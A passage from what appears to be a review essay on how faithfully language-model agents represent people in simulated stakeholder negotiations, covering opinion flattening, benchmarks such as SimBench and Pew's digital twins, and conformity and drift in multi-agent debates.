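Li and colleagues give the mathematics behind this. Suppose a share pⱼ of a group holds opinion j, and the model gives that opinion with probability qⱼ. The chance that the model's answer matches a randomly chosen member is

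U = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ.

The rate at which a model's answers match people's answers is highest when the model always gives the most common opinion. If 60 per cent of a group want ramps and 40 per cent don't, a model that always answers "ramps" matches 60 per cent of the time. A model that copies the split exactly matches only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time. Training or selecting agents by their match rate therefore favours agents that never give the minority's opinion.

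The effect appears in real data. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 two questions from a 2020 US election survey, one about abortion and one about unauthorised immigrants. They wrote a persona for each of 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion, and recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer. The table shows the expected match rates, weighted by each group's share of the population.

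| Way of answering | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Always the group's most common answer | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Exactly the group's real proportions | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Both models score higher than a perfect copy of the public would. If all 395 groups count equally, the order changes, and on abortion GPT-4's 0.55 is well below the perfect copy's 0.70. But the survey had about 6,500 respondents, an average of 16 per group, and many groups must have been much smaller. In a group with one respondent, the most common answer and the real proportions both reduce to that person's answer, so both benchmarks always match it and their scores are inflated.

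### Matching distributions

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, avoid this problem by scoring whole distributions. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries, and covers opinions, personality tests, economic choices and moral dilemmas. A model receives a description of a group and a multiple-choice question, and predicts what share of the group chose each option. The score is

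100 × (1 − distance from the real answers / distance of an even spread from the real answers),

where both distances are total variation distances. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction no better than giving every option an equal share scores 0. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when real people do split evenly.)

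One of Pew Research Center's questions, on whether abortion should be legal, shows how severe this test can be.

| Answer | US adults (%) | Digital twins (%) | Even spread (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal in all cases | 23 | 13 | 25 |
| Legal in most cases | 37 | 49 | 25 |
| Illegal in most cases | 28 | 37 | 25 |
| Illegal in all cases | 11 | 0 | 25 |

Overall support for legal abortion was similar in the two groups, with 62 per cent of the twins and 60 per cent of real adults favouring it in all or most cases. But the twins' distribution of answers is 21 points from the real one, further than an even spread, which is about 16 points away. By the simple formula, the twins score about −35 on this question. They would also have misled a mediator, because no twin rejects every abortion, although one American in nine does.

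Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.80 on SimBench, the highest of the 45 models tested, all of which date from 2025 or earlier. Ten models scored below zero. Averaged over very different tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's predictions closed about two-fifths of the gap between an even spread of answers and people's actual answers. Hu and colleagues call this result "meaningful but modest", which seems fair.

For stakeholder agents, the variation between tasks matters more than the average score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2 on a set of US opinion surveys, 5.5 on choices between risky gambles, and −38.2 on one large collection of moral dilemmas. Hu and colleagues conclude that models predict stated opinions better than choices. The survey and gamble scores fit that conclusion, but the dilemma results are less clear, because the same model scored 70.7 on a related set of classic dilemmas. Still, a budget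 negotiation consists of choices, so a model's success with opinion surveys is weak evidence that it can predict what Agnes would give up.

SimBench also compares assistant models with *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have not had the extra training that turns them into helpful assistants. On questions where most people agree, this training raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as people disagreed more, and on the most evenly divided questions the assistant models did worse than the base models. Questions about value conflicts are likely to be among the divided ones. Part of the difference may come from the method, since Hu and colleagues read probabilities directly from the base models but asked the assistant models to write percentages. They argue that this lets each kind of model perform at its best.

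Predicting percentages for a group is also a different task from playing one of its members. Pew Research Center notes that estimates for a whole group are generally more accurate than the combined answers of twins, but it chose twins to see where the errors came from. SimBench scores may therefore overstate how well a model can speak as one wheelchair user. Each question in the benchmark is also independent of the others, so the benchmark can't test whether an agent would change its position during talks as a person would.

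### The Pew results

The twins' estimates differed from the real ones by 12 percentage points on average, and by more than 15 points on about 28 per cent of questions. The average error was 12.5 points for White adults, 13.9 for Hispanic adults and 15.1 for Black adults. It was highest for Republicans, at 16.1, so the groups a model represents worst are not always the ones people usually call marginalised.

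Some errors arose because events changed people's opinions but not their agents' answers. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), real approval of President Trump fell from 37 per cent in January to 34 per cent in April, while the twins' approval stayed at 46 per cent. Nearly all of the error was among Republicans, some of whom had changed their minds while their twins' answers stayed the same. A simulation of a town would have the same problem if somebody broke a hip on the cobbles in March, residents changed their opinions as a result, and the agents were still based on last year's opinions.

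The twins also knew more than real people. Almost all of them could identify a right guaranteed by the First Amendment and the purpose of NATO, but fewer than six in ten real adults could. Real people were about four times as likely to choose "not sure" when the survey offered it. These differences could make a simulated dispute look more like a pure value conflict than the real one is. If every agent knows what everything costs and holds a firm opinion about it, the agents won't have the misunderstandings that took up part of the discussions in Montreal.

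The errors also depended on the model. When Pew compared models' answers with people's on a subset of questions, GPT-5.1 made the public look more extreme than it is and Claude Opus 4.6 made it look more moderate. Yan and colleagues found that two models voted for different sales taxes in Chicago, but they had no real votes to compare the models' votes with.

Pew used only US respondents and mostly political questions, and it ran Claude on a low reasoning setting. The low setting probably matters little, since extra reasoning barely changed models' scores on SimBench. Opinions about paving may also be less volatile than opinions about a president. But Pew built its twins with detailed profiles and a recent model, and few stakeholder simulations have shown that their agents do better.

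### Flattening

*Flattening* is the loss of differences within a group, so that its simulated members all sound alike. Wang and colleagues found that language models flatten identity groups and exaggerate stereotypes. Shi and Haupt describe that study as the most systematic evidence of the problem.

Pew's twins sometimes made an attitude that is fairly common in a group look nearly universal. Their answers put the share of Hispanic adults who were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup at 97 per cent, when the real figure was 43. They also put the share of Republicans with a favourable view of Israel at 95 per cent (really 58) and the share of Democrats who called billionaires bad for the country at 86 per cent (really 45). Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 47 per cent of questions had at least one answer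 that no twin chose, which never happened in the human surveys.

Flattening shrinks differences within groups. It also increases differences between groups, as Smith (2026) observes in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. In a simulated town meeting, wheelchair users would then all agree with one another and disagree with seniors more than real wheelchair users do. The meeting might also include nobody like the seniors who use wheelchairs, who share interests with both groups.

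Shi and Haupt looked for the same effect among experts. They collected the profiles and survey answers of 277 professional philosophers and had seven models (one a further-trained version of another) answer as each philosopher. The models answered up to 100 questions, such as whether God exists or whether capital punishment is permissible. On a scale from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept", the philosophers' answers to a question had an average variance of 0.062, which was 1.4 to 2.4 times the models' variances of 0.026 to 0.043.

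The models relied heavily on professional labels. In a larger survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to accept an Aristotelian view of practical reason. The gap averaged 69 points in the models' answers. The strongest correlation between any professional or personal characteristic and any opinion was 0.29 in the larger survey and 0.57 among the 277 philosophers, but 0.93 in GPT-5.1's answers. These results are a reason to be cautious about role-based panels like Zohny's.

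The size of the collapse is less certain than its direction. Shi and Haupt set the models to always give their most probable answer. If a model assigns a 60 per cent probability to "accept" for philosophers with some profile, it will answer "accept" for all of them, so some of the lost variety comes from this setting. The philosophers had also answered only 19 per cent of the questions. If they skipped questions on which they had no firm view, their remaining answers would be more spread out than a full set. But Pew's twins and the models in the abortion study show the same loss of variety under other methods, so these two problems are unlikely to explain the whole collapse.

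Adding detail to a profile can change a simulated group's opinion as well as narrow it. Li and colleagues asked the abortion question with no persona, then with sex only, then with race, education and religion added in turn. In a real survey, the answers of smaller groups always add up to the answer of the larger group that contains them, but GPT-4's answers did not. With up to three characteristics, its most common answer was that a woman should always be able to choose. When the personas also included religion, the most common answer across the combined groups was that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or to save the woman's life. About half of the real respondents chose the first answer and under a quarter chose the second, so the more detailed personas represented the country less accurately. The models were more consistent on immigration, probably because they gave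 the same answer for nearly every persona.

Li and colleagues consider two explanations for flattening. The training text may over-represent some opinions, in which case more varied text would help. Or training may reward a model for giving the most likely answer, so that even a model with perfect knowledge of a group's opinions would repeat the most common one. They think the second explanation is probable and has been neglected. Their equation shows that rewarding a model for matching people's answers creates this incentive, but it doesn't prove that this happened in GPT-4.

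### Why flattening matters for the worst-off group

Worst-group utility depends on a single group's values, so an error in those values affects it in full. The same error would have one-sixth the effect on an average over six groups.

Suppose some of the town's wheelchair users put ramps first, as Agnes's agent does, and others put a smooth surface and lighting first, as Agnes does. A flattened simulation includes only those who put ramps first. It gives package B (strip, ramps and benches) 75 points for wheelchair users and 65 for seniors, so it reports a worst-group utility of 65. The package is worth only 55 to Agnes and those who share her priorities. Package B is still the best of the original three for whoever is worst off, but the simulation wrongly identifies seniors as the worst off, and none of its agents would ask for better lighting for wheelchair users like Agnes.

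The direction of the error is hard to predict. If the flattened agent asks for something cheap that most packages include, its group will look well served. If it always asks for the most expensive item, the group will look impossible to satisfy, and a planner might start to see the group as the obstacle.

There is little evidence on small and overlapping groups because surveys rarely include enough of their members. Hu and colleagues found that models on SimBench did worse when asked about a specific group than about the general population. Scores fell by 1.2 points for groups defined by gender and 9.9 for groups defined by religious practice. They had picked questions on which groups differ most, so they treat these losses as an upper bound. Agents in a simulated street negotiation usually represent combinations of groups, such as older women on low incomes, but Hu and colleagues could not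 test these because too few respondents belonged to each one.

In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues tested whether models could replace human participants in research on stereotypes. They asked 193 people and five open models to judge 50 groups defined by overlapping identities. The models rated groups such as Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than people did, and White heterosexual men more positively. The researchers measured how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn the models' set of ratings into the human set. This distance was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline for variation among the human ratings.

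Khan and colleagues also checked whether the models matched people equally well across subgroups, using a ratio with a threshold of four-fifths. All five models fell below the threshold for disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status. Khan and colleagues call the resulting harm epistemic because it misrepresents these groups in their role as sources of knowledge.

Khan and colleagues measured how models judge a group, not how they speak as one of its members. In a stakeholder simulation, the same model usually does both. It writes the wheelchair user's lines and also decides, as the planner or the shopkeeper, how much weight to give them. If the model shares the biases they measured, it could distort both the disabled party's values and the other agents' reactions to them. None of these studies has tested the two effects together.

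Flattening a group's views misrepresents fewer people when nearly all of its members agree. Few wheelchair users want a step in a doorway, so an agent that objects to the step will represent almost all of them.

### What the remedies recover

One proposed remedy is to give the model a first-person life story instead of an instruction such as "act as a wheelchair user". The model then continues a particular person's text, so it may rely less on a general idea of the group. Argyle and colleagues used backstories because they expected direct questions to bring out the biases of the training data. But Li and colleagues point out that Argyle's team compared the results mainly within broad groups such as parties and races. Agreement at that level doesn't show that a backstory restores the differences among people in a narrower group, such as older Black voters with degrees.

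Giving agents more facts about each person has helped less than one might expect. In the Serbian study, fuller profiles hardly improved the predictions. Pew's twins had 71 extra attitudes each and were still off by 12 points. Agents based on Park and colleagues' interviews seem to do much better, perhaps because an interview records what a person chooses to mention and why. But Park and colleagues compared agents with individuals, while Pew compared national percentages, so we can't tell from these two results how much of the improvement comes from the interviews.

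Training models on human answers can bring their answers closer to people's, at least in some tests. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million answers from some 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. They report that their best model's predictions matched human answers 36 per cent better in studies outside its training data. Shi and Haupt trained a model on about 3,400 examples from philosophers. This made the correlations between answers to different questions more realistic but reduced the variety of answers, and on 15 questions the model gave the same answer for every philosopher. They had trained it to prefer each philosopher's real position to the opposite one, and suggest that this may have led it to learn a single correct answer per question.

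SimBench shows a similar trade-off. Centaur, a Llama model trained on a large collection of psychology experiments, scored 8.54, while the ordinary assistant version of the same model scored 16.56. Both beat the untrained model, Centaur by preserving the variety in people's answers and the assistant by getting the consensus questions right. A developer simulating a value conflict might reasonably prefer Centaur's kind of improvement despite its lower overall score.

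SimBench scores rose steadily with model size, and across eight models they were closely correlated (0.94) with scores on a hard test of knowledge and reasoning. If that relationship holds, newer models should simulate people better without any special effort. But each further gain required multiplying the model's size, and GPT-5.1 was no better than the older GPT-4o at preserving variety among philosophers. Pew's test of a 2026 model still found a large error, but it used a different measure from SimBench, so it can't show whether progress has continued. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls silicon sampling, in which a model's answers replace people's, unreliable and mainly studies other uses of a model's predictions.

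### Judging an agent's reasons

Some planning studies report a human check that looks like one of these comparisons but tests something else. The paper on Intelli-Planner, an urban-planning system that uses language models, reports a *kappa* of 0.80 to 0.82 on 50 samples. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

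For instance, if two raters each approve 80 per cent of the samples, they will agree on 68 per cent by chance. A kappa of 0.80 then means they agree on about 94 per cent, or 47 of the 50 samples. That is high agreement, though 50 samples are few for a system that represents many kinds of residents.

But the people in this check judged only whether an agent's reasoning was sound. They did not state their own values for comparison, so an agent could pass by reasoning soundly from the wrong priorities. An agent for wheelchair users might argue that the town should build ramps first, because a step keeps wheelchair users out of a shop and ramps cost less than full paving. Any careful reader would call that sound, and Agnes might too, even though she would still rather have the smooth surface.

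The check can catch agents that contradict themselves or ignore the budget. To find out whether the agents represent residents' values, the researchers would have to ask wheelchair users to divide their own 100 points before seeing their agent's division, and then compare the two person by person. With 50 people instead of 50 samples of reasoning, they could also see how much the wheelchair users differ from one another, and whether their agents differ as much.

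## Comparisons of agents' bargaining with human bargaining

Suppose the town does that, and Agnes's agent enters the talks with her own 100 points, which favour package C (strip, benches and lighting) over package B (strip, ramps and benches). The shopkeepers want B because it puts ramps at their doors. After ten rounds, Agnes's agent says it can accept B.

The announcement could have at least three explanations. It may be a *reasoned compromise*. Perhaps the planner mentioned that the electricity company will replace the street lamps next spring anyway, so ramps would be the better use of the money and Agnes might have agreed to them herself. It may instead be *conformity*, where the agent accepted B because three other speakers already had, and would have held out for C if they had preferred C. Or it may be *drift*, a return to the views a model expresses when nobody has given it a role.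 In that case, the language model may have a general assumption that wheelchair users want ramps, which outweighed Agnes's points as the talks went on.

### A test that separates the three

Researchers can distinguish these explanations by asking each agent the same private questions before and after the talks. Beforehand, the agent divides its points and rates the packages several times, because its answers vary by chance. The researchers also ask the model these questions without giving it a role, to learn its default views. They then run the talks repeatedly with different speaking orders, and in some runs the other parties state their positions without giving reasons.

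| Explanation | Effect of changing who speaks first | Effect of removing the others' reasons | Private values afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned compromise | Small | Large | Unchanged, or changed by a new fact |
| Conformity | Large | Small | Closer to the other speakers', or unchanged if the agent gave way only in public |
| Drift | Small | Small | Closer to the model's default views |

People conform too, and an agent that never conformed would be as unrealistic as one that always did, so the researchers also need human groups to do the same task. The Montreal group ratings can't provide this comparison because they don't include private ratings from after the discussion.

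A weakness of the test is that an agent's private answer is less private than a person's. Agnes can go home and think, but her agent answers with the whole transcript still in its prompt and may continue in the agreeable tone of the talks.

### People and their digital twins

In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) ran much of this test with people. They put 2,788 Americans into 697 groups of four and gave each group one of 107 controversial statements. Participants privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6, met the other three members one at a time, and then gave a second private rating. At each meeting, they wrote a short post and chatted for four minutes. The researchers built a digital twin of each person from their demographic details, first rating, reasons and first post, and let the twins continue the discussion on their own.

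The table shows the change in the standard deviation of opinions within a group, averaged over the groups set aside for testing. A negative number means that opinions moved closer together.

| Groups | Public posts | Private opinions |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on human discussions | −0.11 | −0.06 |

The ordinary model's private opinions converged more than three times as much as people's. The difference in public posts is small compared with the reported uncertainty (±0.17 for people and ±0.14 for the model), so the private opinions are better evidence of a difference between the model and people. The problem also seems different from the surface-level consensus in AgentMediation, because these agents changed their private answers even more than their public ones.

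Both people and agents tended to move towards their conversation partners' opinions, but the agents moved too readily, which looks like conformity. One example could also be drift towards the model's own views. A participant who called mainstream news biased and billionaire-owned kept that opinion throughout, but their twin said it had changed its mind, praised transparency and fact-checkers, and finished at 6, the opposite end of the scale. One would need the model's answers about news organisations without a role to tell whether the twin's partners or the model's own views moved it.

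Some of the convergence may also have been reasonable, because the topics included a question of fact (whether the planets influence personality) as well as a question of values (whether euthanasia can be justified). *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Chuang, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier evidence that human groups can reach more accurate beliefs by deliberating, even when their members are partisan. Converging on the facts about astrology makes a group's beliefs more accurate, but a group that converges on euthanasia may have lost a minority's view.

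Fine-tuning on human discussions brought the groups' convergence closer to that of human groups, even on topics absent from the model's training. Two other small models also improved. But errors remained in predicting how individuals would change their minds. The participants had nothing to divide and no need to agree, so the experiment tests how agents respond to argument but not how they make concessions.

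### Drift towards the model's own views

The best-known evidence of drift comes from a much older model, GPT-3.5. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, had it play a Republican, a Democrat and a "default" agent with no political identity. The agents repeatedly rated their own attitudes from 0 to 10 during the debate. When the default agent leaned towards one party's position, the other party's partisan moved towards that position. When it had no clear leaning, both partisans moved towards the middle.

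This pattern alone could be conformity, since the default agent took part and might have persuaded the others. But the partisans still moved towards the model's own leaning when the default agent was absent. Separating drift from conformity requires this kind of comparison.

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) points out another sign of drift in these results. When two agents of the same party talked, their attitudes stayed the same or moved towards the centre, so they did not reinforce each other as people in an echo chamber would. The paper also notes that Taubenfeld's agents rated themselves, and suggests using a separate model as a judge, although the judge may have its own political leanings.

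In a stakeholder simulation, drift is more damaging than random error because it always favours the same side. If a model is slightly biased towards compromise packages with some greenery, all the settlements from a hundred runs will lean towards greenery. Their consistency might look like evidence of what residents want.

### Who speaks first

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, varied the order in which models spoke. They took 1,000 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit community where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was at fault, and chose those on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated them in pairs. In each round, a model gave one of five verdicts and explained it. A debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds. The researchers instructed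 the models to find the correct verdict and not to change sides just to reach consensus.

In the simultaneous version, neither model saw the other's answer until the round was over.

| Debate | Agreed in round 1 (%) | Revised first verdict (%) | Never agreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1 | Claude 28.2, GPT 3.1 | 9.4 |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0 | Claude 34.1, Gemini 33.3 | 11.5 |
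| GPT and Gemini | 53.6 | GPT 0.6, Gemini 41.2 | 17.4 |

The revision rates understate the contrast because they include dilemmas on which the models agreed from the start and had no reason to revise. When Claude and GPT began a debate in disagreement, Claude changed its verdict in about 83 per cent of cases and GPT in 9 per cent. When GPT and Gemini began in disagreement, GPT changed its verdict in 1 per cent.

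GPT-4.1 therefore looks extremely stubborn, but it behaved quite differently when the models took turns. When Claude spoke first, nearly 90 per cent of its debates with GPT ended in the first round. They agreed on only 66 per cent of the dilemmas when they answered separately, so about seven in ten of their disagreements disappeared when GPT saw Claude's verdict before giving its own. When GPT spoke first, only 40 per cent of debates ended in the first round. This is lower than their rate of agreement when they answered separately, so Claude may sometimes have rejected verdicts that it would have given on its own.

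Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate inertia, the tendency to repeat one's own previous verdict, from conformity, the tendency to adopt other models' verdicts. Each other model that had already given a verdict in the same round raised GPT's odds of giving that verdict about ninefold and Gemini's about fivefold, but hardly changed Claude's. GPT also had the most inertia. It readily adopted other models' verdicts before giving its own, but rarely changed its verdict afterwards.

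A simulation designer could produce either behaviour without changing the description of the party's values. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' scorable game, for instance, the company opens with its ideal deal. If the residents' agent behaves as GPT-4.1 did, it may accept more of that deal than it would if it stated its own position first. Designers can reduce this risk by having all agents write down their opening positions before seeing any others.

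The study also recorded which values the models appealed to. GPT put more emphasis on personal autonomy and honest communication, while Claude and Gemini more often mentioned empathy and constructive dialogue. After changing their verdicts, Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT's values of personal liberty. GPT most often adopted "empathy and understanding", though it seldom changed its verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen treat adopted values as a rough measure of which values were most convincing. But GPT's values would have been adopted more often even if they were no more convincing, because GPT's opponents made nearly all the changes of verdict.

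When models reached agreement after an initial dispute, the overlap between the values they cited rose by 30 to 60 per cent. One model may have persuaded another, or a model that changed its verdict may have repeated the other's reasons to explain the change. The debates didn't include a version without reasons, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

Prompts had a limited effect on the models' conduct. Telling the models to value consensus as much as correctness led to more revisions, especially by GPT, but did not increase agreement. Telling them to convince their opponent reduced both revisions and agreement. GPT remained the least flexible of the three models when prompts gave more weight to consensus.

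No human groups debated the same dilemmas, so the study can't show whether Claude's 83 per cent or GPT's 9 per cent is closer to what people would do. Each experiment ran only once, and newer models have replaced all three. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also tested DeepSeek-V3.2, the model that plays the disputants in *SoCRATES*. It had slightly more inertia than GPT-4.1 and, unlike GPT, became less likely to give a verdict that another model had just given. A mediator's score on *SoCRATES* may therefore partly measure how well the mediator handles one model's unusual tendency to disagree.

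Studies published in 2026 use different tasks, so they don't show whether newer models revise their verdicts at the same rates. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, report that interaction can magnify a model's biases, create new ones or reverse its preferences. The effect does not grow steadily with the size of the group, which suggests that results from pairs of models may not apply to larger groups. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) measures each model's tendencies with a questionnaire before it plays Werewolf, a game in which players with different information argue and vote. A designer could use a similar questionnaire to check that the seniors' agent isn't simply more compliant than the planner's.

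### Groups of agents and groups of people

*Comparing Collective Behavior of LLM and Human Groups* (Stephenson, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 985 human games of Dungeons & Dragons, in which players improvise a story together, as a baseline for groups of agents. In seven simulated games that copied the characters, opening scene and turn order of real ones, the agents were more cohesive and less creative than people, according to the companion abstract, *Personas in Groups*. Giving the agents simple personas did not correct this. The comparison is limited by the small number of simulated games and by measures based only on the text.

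*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) reports almost the opposite problem. Groups of people and groups of models played a guessing game in which the group had to converge on a target. As people got closer, many of them stopped changing their guesses, while the models kept switching throughout. In large groups, 19 per cent of human players never changed their guess after the first round, which left less for the others to coordinate. No model did this in any condition. In a budget negotiation, a similar agent might abandon a good package just because it had another turn.

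These results are compatible, because an agent can be friendly in conversation and still be unable to keep to one position. Both differ from human behavior, in which some people keep their positions and the rest adjust to them.

As with survey answers, agents can match a group's overall behaviour without matching that of its individual members. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, a preprint, compares nine open models with people in a networked *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by exploiting others but everyone does better if all cooperate. It selects one model that reproduced how human cooperation first declined and then levelled off, but the match did not extend uniformly to finer levels of behaviour.

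Voting is simpler to compare than bargaining because voters don't have to persuade each other. In *LLM Voting* (2024), 180 simulated voters and 180 people in an online experiment chose among the same 24 projects for Zurich, with a budget of 60,000 Swiss francs. The simulated voters used GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, which are now old models, and their votes depended on the order of the projects on the ballot. *LLM Voting* also warns that using models as voters could make collective choices less diverse. If the order of a list can change an agent's vote, it is even harder to attribute a change of position during bargaining to a good argument.

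A high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that agents are unrealistic. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had groups of three people complete several tasks with an AI facilitator. In a negotiation over real money, about nine in ten groups agreed on who would share it. Yet in open discussions of policy, participants' opinions moved by an average of only 0.15 on a five-point scale. The tasks were different, and movements in opposite directions could partly cancel in the average, but the results fit a familiar pattern of people accepting a deal without changing their minds. Agents could reach deals equally often by abandoning their values, so the rate of agreement alone wouldn't distinguish them from people.

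Liu and colleagues also cite two comparisons by Kwon and colleagues of agents and people in disputes as evidence that agents systematically miss the dynamics of conflict. Such agents would be poor partners for rehearsing an angry public meeting.

### What makes an adequate representative

An agent may not need to copy everything a person does. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that a representative should lead to equivalent outcomes, even if it uses different words. Their measure of how far a group of agents falls short is

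the maximum, over decision procedures τ and payoff functions g, of L(expected g with the people, expected g with the agents).

Here τ is a way of turning what participants say into a decision, g gives the value of that decision to each participant, and L measures the difference between the two sets of values, so zero is a perfect score. Agnes's agent wouldn't have to complain about broken promises if her complaints never affected the settlement. But an agent that sounds almost exactly like her could fail, because small errors in each message may add up over a long negotiation.

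Jarrett and colleagues tested AI agents as replacements for people, using data from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom wrote opinions on political questions and then criticised an AI mediator's draft statements. The data covered 1,662 such episodes and 2,290 people. They trained models to write each participant's criticism from the question, the participant's opinion and the draft statement, then checked whether the revised statement would have been equally acceptable to the people the agents replaced. The estimated loss in acceptability was small or absent with trained agents, while untrained agents made the statements clearly worse.

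One participant had accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained agent expressed the same concern. The smaller one just agreed with the draft, as a conforming agent would.

When the researchers replaced only one person's criticism, a language-model judge found the revised statements about equally similar to the originals whichever agent had written the replacement. Jarrett and colleagues attribute this to the mediator, which tended to disregard unusual criticisms. If a procedure ignores a participant, nothing she says would change the result, so a definition of representation based on outcomes counts any agent as representing her perfectly. The definition guards against this by taking the worst case over many procedures, but the experiment used only one. Researchers who adopt this standard should include at least one procedure that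 gives a lone objector some power, such as a veto.

The experiment also left out most of the bargaining process. People wrote the opening opinions, and participants never saw one another's comments, so the agents had no other speakers to conform to. Another model estimated how much each person would like the result, though Jarrett and colleagues say that human endorsement would be a firmer basis for judging a representative. They recommend using the agents for simulation, not as substitutes for people in real decisions.

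### Checking negotiations against the record

Researchers can compare simulated political negotiations with records of real ones. In *Large Language Model Multi Agent Systems*, Arnold, Cross and colleagues aim to simulate closed talks, whose minutes may stay secret for about 25 years. They propose developing their agents on committees of the European Parliament, where live streams and position briefings show much of the process. The agents would start from a real negotiating document, bargain and vote over several rounds, and produce a final document that researchers could compare with the real one. The conference abstract reports no results. Politicians may bargain differently when nobody is filming them, so a match with public committees would be only indirect evidence of how well the agents simulate closed talks.

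Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, use the record more narrowly. They predict how individual members vote and check whether the predictions stay the same when the model reads arguments for the other side. This is a useful test for conformity, but a vote comes after the bargaining, so predicting it correctly doesn't show how the parties agreed on the text.

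*Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulates the bargaining itself, with agents playing the three parties that formed the Flemish government after the 2019 election: the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld. Van Mulders and colleagues argue that ordinary assistants are too neutral and agreeable for this role, so they fine-tuned a version of Google's Gemma 3 for each party in two stages. Each model first learned to answer citizens' questions in its party's voice, then learned from pairs of answers to prefer the party's position to a neutral or opposing one. During the talks, each agent also looked up relevant passages in its party's manifesto.

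The agents negotiated 22 policy areas over four rounds. A model playing the *formateur*, the politician who leads coalition talks, drafted the agreement. In early tests, an untrained model in this role favoured the moderate parties, even though the researchers had told it how much voting power each party had. They replaced it with the model trained on the manifesto of the N-VA, the largest party, and instructed it to act as a neutral broker. The simulated formateur therefore had a stake in the outcome, although the real one would also have belonged to the largest party.

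Another language model compared the simulated provisions with the real coalition agreement and traced where each had come from.

| Origin of provision | Share of all provisions (%) | In real agreement (%) | Partly in it (%) | Absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto position kept intact | 43.7 | 13.9 | 38.9 | 47.2 |
| Manifesto position weakened | 13.7 | 4.5 | 42.3 | 53.2 |
| Combination of parties' positions | 13.7 | 14.2 | 44.7 | 41.1 |
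| Added before the talks, without a manifesto source | 6.8 | 5.6 | 35.2 | 59.2 |
| Invented during the talks | 22.1 | 4.0 | 20.7 | 75.4 |
| All | 100 | 9.9 | 35.9 | 54.2 |

Van Mulders and colleagues call it notable that nearly half of the simulated provisions matched the real agreement at least partly. Many of those missing from the real agreement contained invented budgets, deadlines or institutions. The comparison also shows that provisions with a source in a manifesto are more likely to appear in the real agreement, which could help an analyst decide which parts of a simulated agreement to discard.

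The results are weaker evidence about whether the agents bargain like parties. A list of pledges copied from the three manifestos would also match parts of the real agreement, and the researchers don't report how many. Without that baseline, we can't tell what the simulated talks added. They also didn't compare their trained agents with agents that were only prompted, or check a sample of the automatic labels against human judgement. They list both as future work.

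The row for weakened positions shows that when a party's agent made a concession, the resulting provision appeared in the real agreement only 4.5 per cent of the time, about a third as often as positions the agents kept intact. The agents may have conceded on the wrong issues, or on the right issues by the wrong amount. Either would be unsurprising, because the agents learned from manifestos, which set out what a party wants but rarely what it will give up.

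### Whether a more stubborn agent is more faithful

If agents give way too easily, there is a good case for making them more stubborn. An agent that represents a minority fails at its purpose if it yields to the majority. *DEBATE* supports this case, since training agents on its human discussions made them more resistant and made groups of agents behave more like human groups.

But that training worked because it used records of how people respond, including when they change their minds. An agent trained only to defend a manifesto gets no such information. Agents can also be too resistant to changing their views. In *DEBATE*, the fine-tuned Llama's private opinions converged slightly less than people's. GPT-4.1 almost never revised its verdicts, which would be odd in a human committee.

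People are also stubborn about some things and flexible about others. Agnes would give up the benches with little regret, might trade the ramps for better lighting, and would walk out if the town dropped the smooth strip. An agent that insisted equally on all four would misrepresent her as badly as one that gave them all up. She could even lose the strip if the other parties tired of the agent arguing over the benches and settled without it.

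A researcher can look for this pattern by giving Agnes and her agent the same series of offers and comparing which ones they refuse. Each offer should take something away and give something back. The offers should also come with arguments and some pressure from the other parties, because Agnes may answer a questionnaire differently than she would answer a room full of impatient shopkeepers.

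## Experiments and field trials in which real people take part

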